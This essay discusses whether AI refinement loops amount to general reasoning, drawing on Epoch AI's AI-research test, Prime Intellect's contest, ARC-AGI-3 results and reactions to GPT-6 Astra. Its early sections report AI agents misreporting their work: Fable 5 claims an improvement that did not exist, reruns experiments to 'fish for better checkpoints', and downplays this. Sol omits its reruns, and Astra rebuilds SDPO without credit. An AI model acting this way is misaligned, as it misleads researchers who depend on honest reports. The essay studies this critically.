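AI research also has measurable objectives, since a better training method produces a model that scores higher. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether this is enough for a model to invent such a method. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to find a new way of improving an already trained language model, and compared their results with SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

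Sol and Fable 5 could both propose changes, write the code, run experiments and analyse the results, so all the parts of a refinement loop were in place. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method made training much slower, and at equal training time the part of it that counted achieved 15%. That part seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although Fable 5 reported one.

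When the agents stopped making progress, they reran almost identical experiments, which gives a useless method more chances to look good. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its report.

Reporting only the best of several runs can make a method look better than it is. In a contest run by the company Prime Intellect and described in its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents try to train a small language model to an error of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent has to train the model eight times with random seeds it can't change, and the average error must be below 3.27859. A method whose true average is exactly 3.28 would pass only about once in a thousand tries, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single runs.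 With that much variation, an agent that could run the same method ten times and report only the best result would get below 3.27859 about three times in four.

Gideoni and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for ways of combining several model calls to solve competition mathematics. The designs that scored best over three evaluations all did worse on new problems than a simple majority vote.

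Epoch AI also tested newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the study by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. Implementing the method was therefore difficult too, even for models that knew it. But this is one method on one task, and other inventions may be easier to rediscover.

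Fable 5 did far better in Prime Intellect's contest. It cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, when the best human result was 2,600. That closes 81.7% of the gap:

$$\frac{3290 - 2726}{3290 - 2600} = \frac{564}{690} \approx 81.7\%$$

Sol closed 35.9%. These percentages aren't comparable with Epoch AI's, because they measure progress toward a different human result. Across 153 runs by 18 models, no agent produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes all resembled published ones, and agents could add them up a few steps at a time. A measurable objective is most useful for this kind of work, because it shows whether each small change helped. It gives little help in finding a method that has to be mostly right before it improves the score at all.

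Most of the models in the contest produced similar ideas, but the better ones experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, removed old changes that no longer helped, and returned to ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the method. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of bugs in its own code. Once no single change helped, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together.

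## Whether refinement loops count as general reasoning

The better agents in Prime Intellect's contest experimented much as careful engineers do, yet none of them found a fundamentally new method. These agents already do general reasoning if it means following a procedure, such as guessing, testing and revising, but the evidence is harder to interpret if it means coping with problems that nobody prepared the system for. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the second meaning, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

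### "Refinement is intelligence"

Mike Knoop made the boldest claim for refinement loops in ARC Prize's review of the 2025 contest: "From an information theory perspective, refinement is intelligence." In the next sentence he wrote that AGI would still need new ideas, so he can't have meant that a loop is enough for AGI. He supported the remark with a link to Wolff's *Information compression, intelligence, computing, and mathematics* (2013).

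Wolff argues that much of perception, learning, computing and mathematics is compression, which means finding patterns that match and merging them into one. For example, the name "New York" stands in for a whole city, a function saves a programmer from writing the same steps twice, and the equation *s* = *gt*²/2 replaces a table of distances fallen, however long. Compression also helps with prediction, since a pattern that has often repeated, such as black clouds followed by rain, will probably repeat again.

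Refinement plays little part in Wolff's account. The closest thing to it is heuristic search, which Wolff describes as searching in stages and keeping only the most promising areas at each stage. This is just a practical way to find good matches when there are too many to check. Wolff also holds that children can learn a grammar, and filter out the mistakes they hear, without anyone correcting them. A refinement loop does need a feedback signal, although compression could be that signal.

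The paper therefore supports Knoop only if each revision makes the candidate a better compression of the data. CompressARC and AlexNot meet this condition because description length is part of what they minimise, but most loops don't. In the falling-cells puzzle, a model could raise its score from 1/3 to 1 by adding a special case for each pair it got wrong. The resulting program would be about as long as the answers stored in it, so the loop would have refined the program without compressing the data.

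The title of Case and Danger's paper suggests a more useful division, in which understanding is compression, problem-solving is search, and intuition is pattern-matching. In these terms, a refinement loop is the search, and the base model supplies the intuition about where to look. Whether the result involves any understanding depends on what the score rewards. The search can be general in the sense that it works on many subjects. For example, a second version of AlexNot rediscovers known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements.

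### People also guess, test and revise

Another argument that refinement loops count as general reasoning is that people reason this way too. Zeng and colleagues write that their harness has models "play like physicists". A physicist has to decide what the objects are before stating a law about them and has to act while the law is still provisional, and Schema's agents do both.

The comparison is fair for the procedure, but blind search follows the same procedure. Dyachenko's genetic search proposes and tests thousands of programs, and few people would call its random changes reasoning. The difference must be the quality of the guesses, which we can judge by how few the system needs.

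Here the games are much better evidence than the static puzzles, because every guess adds to the player's action count. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers limited the role of luck by running up to a million random actions in each game and requiring that random play could not solve any level after the first. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so most of its guesses must have been good. Inferring unstated rules from that little experience is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by reasoning, whatever goes on inside the network.

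The foundation credits refinement with much of the progress before Astra. It reports that language models answering in a single pass still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, and that models first showed some fluid intelligence when they began to reason at test time. Astra complicates this account because it scored 96.7% on the games with reasoning effort set to none. But the games still returned a new frame after every action, so Astra could revise its ideas from one move to the next even if it did little reasoning between moves.

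### The knowledge and verifier conditions

An objection to all this is that the loops work only on prepared ground. Chollet and colleagues wrote in their report on the 2025 contest that AI systems could reliably automate a domain, with no new science, under two conditions:

1. The model's training data covers the domain well enough.
2. The task provides a feedback signal that can verify an answer.

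Chollet and colleagues added that human reasoning isn't bound to knowledge in the same way, a difference Knoop called strange. Their evidence for the conditions included the 2025 results in competition mathematics and programming, two subjects that are well documented and easy to check. Both are far broader than what language models could handle without reasoning, but the researchers still considered them narrow.

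As stated, the conditions are sufficient for automation. The objection needs them to be necessary, which is a different claim and needs different evidence. Several results from 2026 bear on both:

| Case | What the model knew | Source of feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ARC-AGI-3 games | Objects, movement and games in general, but not these rules | The next frame, and the end of each level | Astra scored up to 99.9% |
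| Riemann hypothesis | The mathematical literature | A mathematician, and Lean for the finished proof | Proved |
| Epoch AI's search for a training method | Machine learning, but not the method that people had found | Experiments with a measurable score | The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain |
| Judging software changes without tests | Programming | None | 53% right, where guessing would score 50% |

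The games weaken the verifier condition. The agents had no program to check whether they had understood a rule, so they made their own test by predicting the next frame and comparing it with the real one. In the games, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the result is immediate. This is a much weaker requirement than a purpose-built verifier, but much of human life doesn't meet it. For example, a school that changes how it teaches reading may wait years for the results and still not know what caused them.

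It is harder to tell whether the games met the knowledge condition, because "domain" is a vague word. Astra hadn't seen the rules of the hidden games, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing ones, but it did know about objects, walls and goals. If that counts as knowing the domain, the condition holds for nearly everything people do and hardly limits anything. If it doesn't, Astra managed without meeting the condition. The proofs raise a similar issue, since they show that a model that knows a field of mathematics can produce new results in it.

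Smaller models fit the original claim better. Inkling 2 Small did well on the static puzzles and very badly on the games, although both rely on the same basic ideas about objects and space. A person who was that good at the puzzles would surely do better on the games. So either the games need abilities that the puzzles don't, or the model's skill depends on having practised that kind of puzzle, and probably both are true.

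The foundation also overstates the contrast with people. A person who has never studied number theory can't contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however well that person reasons. The human tests showed only that members of the public could learn the games on first contact, without training or tools, from knowledge that almost everyone has. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if two of them completed it, so the foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can.

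Epoch AI's test suggests that the conditions aren't always sufficient either, since the models knew machine learning and had a measurable score but still fell short of the human method. Missing knowledge can't be the whole reason, because newer models that had probably read about the method also failed to match it. The conditions seem to describe where a loop can make steady progress, which doesn't mean it can make a discovery there.

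### How much of the work the engineers did

Collecting knowledge and building verifiers is expensive, specialised work, as Chollet and colleagues point out, and people do much of it. The same is true of building harnesses. If engineers have to build new software for each kind of problem, the ability to handle different kinds of problems may come from the engineers rather than the refinement loop.

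The foundation tested this before it released ARC-AGI-3. It hired researchers to build general harnesses, gave them three public games to target, and then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't had access to. Results with the same model varied greatly from game to game. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without that harness.

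The two published examples don't quite support the foundation's conclusion that success on games a harness's builders have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers were working with, so the Duke harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. This counts against calling the harness general, but it looks more like patchy transfer than none. The other conclusion is more secure. A model that scores 97.1% must be able to read the grid and send valid moves, so its 0% in TR87 wasn't due to the format.

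The foundation distinguishes two ways a developer can tailor a system too closely to the benchmark. One is to build it with knowledge of the specific games it will be tested on. To show how little a score on the public games can mean, the foundation released a script that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. The other is to build a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on imitations of them or by writing strategies for them into the harness. The official leaderboard was meant to exclude both, so at first the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It argued that a future AGI shouldn't need help designed for the task.

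OpenAI replied that its two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, aren't hand-holding of this kind. It said its models use both in ChatGPT, in its coding agent Codex, and in training, so switching them off tests a model under conditions it never otherwise runs under. OpenAI also pointed to games outside the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only screen images, and had completed a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended.

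The reply is convincing for these two settings. They contain nothing about grids or games, and they would be just as useful to an agent drafting a contract. They also bring the test closer to what the human players experienced, since every human tester could remember their earlier thinking, and a harness that deletes a model's reasoning after every move takes that ability away. The reply is less convincing for running code. ARC Prize notes that its testers had no code interpreter or scratchpad, so a score from a harness like PRO-LONG measures the model and its tools together.

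Other harnesses fall in between. Rodionov's gives the agent templates for reading and drawing frames, which would be no use for the contract. Strands Agents, a general kit for building agents, has a reported score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3. It needs a small program to play the agent's planned moves and log the results, but any software has to connect to the game somehow. In the research behind it, keeping the history in a log and retrieving only the relevant parts used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores. For a strong model, then, the specialised parts may not be worth their cost.

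The harness can't fully explain Astra's AGI score, although Constantin objected in a headline that the score came from the harness and not the model. The harness added 37 points to Astra's best score, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two features, and that was on the easier public games. Most of the gap between 38.3% and 99.9% must come from the model.

Useful harness ideas also tend to get built into models. The foundation's example is chain of thought, which began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3 and later became the basis of OpenAI's o1. This makes the objection harder to test, because outsiders can't remove the engineers' contribution and measure the difference once it is part of the training. Under Chollet's definition, it doesn't matter much where the contribution is, because anything the developers put in counts as a prior, and a system with more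 priors needs to achieve more to count as equally intelligent.

The foundation has since moved somewhat closer to OpenAI's position. It now publishes a score with each provider's own features next to the score in its standard harness, and treats the two as measuring different things. It still believes an AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which no model has done. The best result in December was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

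### Familiarity with the puzzles

High scores could also come from practice. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think on the static puzzles, the foundation found this line in the model's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained grids of digits and didn't mention ARC or say that the digits stood for colours, but 3 and 6 are green and magenta in ARC's colour code. Even with the correct ten colours, matching them to digits at random would get both right only about once in 90 tries.

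The model had evidently learned the colour code in training. The line suggests that the training data included enough ARC material for the model to recognise the benchmark from the look of the grids. Some exposure is unsurprising, since the public tasks have been online since 2019 and exist partly to teach the format, and knowing that 3 is green doesn't solve a puzzle. The foundation believes that familiarity with the benchmark is helping models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but it can't tell how much, or whether companies brought it about on purpose.

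A hidden test set prevents models from memorising the answers, provided the tasks haven't leaked. But a developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, and can repeat this millions of times. (This is also a refinement loop, one that improves the model's weights.) If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, most of them will be similar to puzzles the model has practised. The model might then need very little reasoning at test time, and its score on the hidden set would look the same as that of a model that worked everything out.

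ARC-AGI-3 makes this more difficult. ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The hidden games are harder, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games. Because they are hidden, they "can't be memorized", as ARC Prize wrote when announcing an early prize in the contest, though there is a small risk of leaks from the semi-private ones. Companies could still have practised on imitations, which they had about five months to make between the benchmark's release and Astra's test. Astra's 99.9% is therefore good evidence that it can learn a game it has never seen, but weaker evidence that it could learn a kind of game it has never practised.

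The drop in a model's score from public to hidden tasks isn't a reliable measure of familiarity, because the two sets can also differ in difficulty, as they deliberately do in ARC-AGI-3. Rewriting the same puzzles with arbitrary symbols in place of the digits would be a more direct check. People who see the puzzles as coloured grids would hardly notice the change. If a model's score fell sharply, the model had probably been relying on the familiar format.

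Practice should not automatically disqualify a result. People come to their first ARC game after years of handling objects and, in many cases, playing video games. Chollet's definition allows for experience as long as the measure takes it into account, but this is difficult because nobody outside the companies knows how much experience their models have had.

### Efficiency in actions and in everything else

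Chollet's 2019 paper makes this precise. Leaving out its weights and averages, the formula has the form

$$\text{intelligence} \sim \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

so a system scores higher if it gets further from what it already knew with less practice. In ARC-AGI-3, the foundation considered several resources that an efficient system would save, including data, time, computing power and risk, and made what it calls the "opinionated decision" to reduce them all to the number of actions.

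This is a sensible way to compare people with machines, since an action in the game is the same thing for both. It also penalises an agent that tries everything. However, it covers only the experience a player gains in the game itself. It leaves out both the search between moves and what came before the game, including Astra's training run on more than 100,000 graphics processors.

By the foundation's standard, a system beats the benchmark when it matches human action efficiency on private games it sees for the first time. With OpenAI's features, Astra did this on the semi-private games. When the foundation announced the games in December 2025, it expected them to require new ideas. It is unclear whether Astra contains any.

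Money gives a different picture. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, and $5 more if they completed it. If a share *q* of attempts succeeds, a completed game costs

$$\frac{12.78}{q} + 5$$

dollars. This comes to about $31 if half the attempts succeed and $69 if only two in ten do. By this estimate, Astra cost between five and eleven times as much as people. That isn't a large gap, considering how quickly the price of a given level of performance has fallen on the earlier benchmarks.

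The foundation also priced only the energy the brain uses, at 0.067 cents per game. By that measure, Astra is about half a million times as expensive. But this compares the cost of a brain's energy alone with the price of a commercial service, which also covers processors, buildings and staff, so we can learn very little from it about the efficiency of either.

On the static puzzles, the time gap between solvers and people has nearly closed. After the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues judged that closing the remaining gap in accuracy was a matter of engineering, but that closing the gap in efficiency needed new scientific ideas. A year later, contest entries had twelve hours on four graphics processors to complete 240 tasks, or three minutes per task, and four teams passed 85%. The foundation's two estimates of how long people take per task are 2.7 minutes and about five minutes. The winning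 systems depend on a great deal of earlier training, though, which Chollet's formula would count against them. The forecast may therefore have been right about efficiency in his sense but wrong about the time and computing power needed to run a solver.

### Reactions to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Fried reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," but was less definite when reporters pressed him. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term no longer mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as it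 once had, and Siegler concluded that it had become a marketing term.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Under this definition, unlike the foundation's, it doesn't matter how much training a system had, how long it searched, or who wrote the harness, as long as the work gets done. Most of the objections above therefore don't apply. But a score on grid games isn't much evidence, because playing them isn't economically valuable. The demonstrations at the launch were more relevant. Astra formatted a legal contract, and OpenAI says it can also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. These show a wide range, but they don't establish that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

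The foundation called Astra a "step-function change" and meaningful progress toward generalisation, but declined to call it AGI. It pointed out that it had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. The foundation has kept the same definition of AGI, although it describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target, and a sceptic could accuse it of raising the standard whenever a model meets it. It changes the test, which can only ever sample a few of the skills people can learn.

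On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, wrote that it looked like a genuine advance (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus, 2026). He considered its notes on the games "*extraordinarily* vindicating" because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. But he didn't accept the scores as proof of AGI. He called the robustness of Astra's modelling the key question, and expected the model to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

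The notes support Marcus's view that symbolic models are useful, but they are weaker evidence that engineers should build symbolic machinery into a system, since Astra seems to have invented its shorthand while playing. He is right that the games provide little evidence about robustness. An agent that has found the correct rule in a deterministic game can rely on it completely, whereas outside the game a rule may hold only most of the time, or stop holding without warning. Marcus also mentioned ten tasks on which he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet in 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of them, though he was writing a month before the first of the autumn's major proofs.

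### Testing invention

At the end of 2024, Chollet proposed that a practical sign of AGI's arrival would be that people can no longer devise tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Several models are near 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so ARC Prize has to look for the next such task. Its website states that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery, and Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. In its analysis of Astra, ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how to evaluate such innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

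The proof of the local smoothing conjecture depended on a new equation that an AI system devised. Mathematicians would normally call that a discovery, so the claim that only humans innovate needs some qualification. But a person had posed the problem in 1991, and people may still be better at choosing which problem to work on, or at seeing that a problem should be stated differently, as Gideoni and colleagues did with the uncertainty inequality.

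Such a benchmark will be hard to design. The earlier ones used tasks that at least two members of the public could solve in a short session, and it isn't obvious that many people could invent something worthwhile in 90 minutes. Scoring will also be difficult, because the foundation can't list the right answers in advance. An answer it had already thought of would hardly be an invention. It could ask people to judge the results, which is slow and likely to cause disagreement, or it could measure what an invention achieves. But if it published that measure, developers would soon use it as a feedback signal in refinement loops designed to raise their scores.
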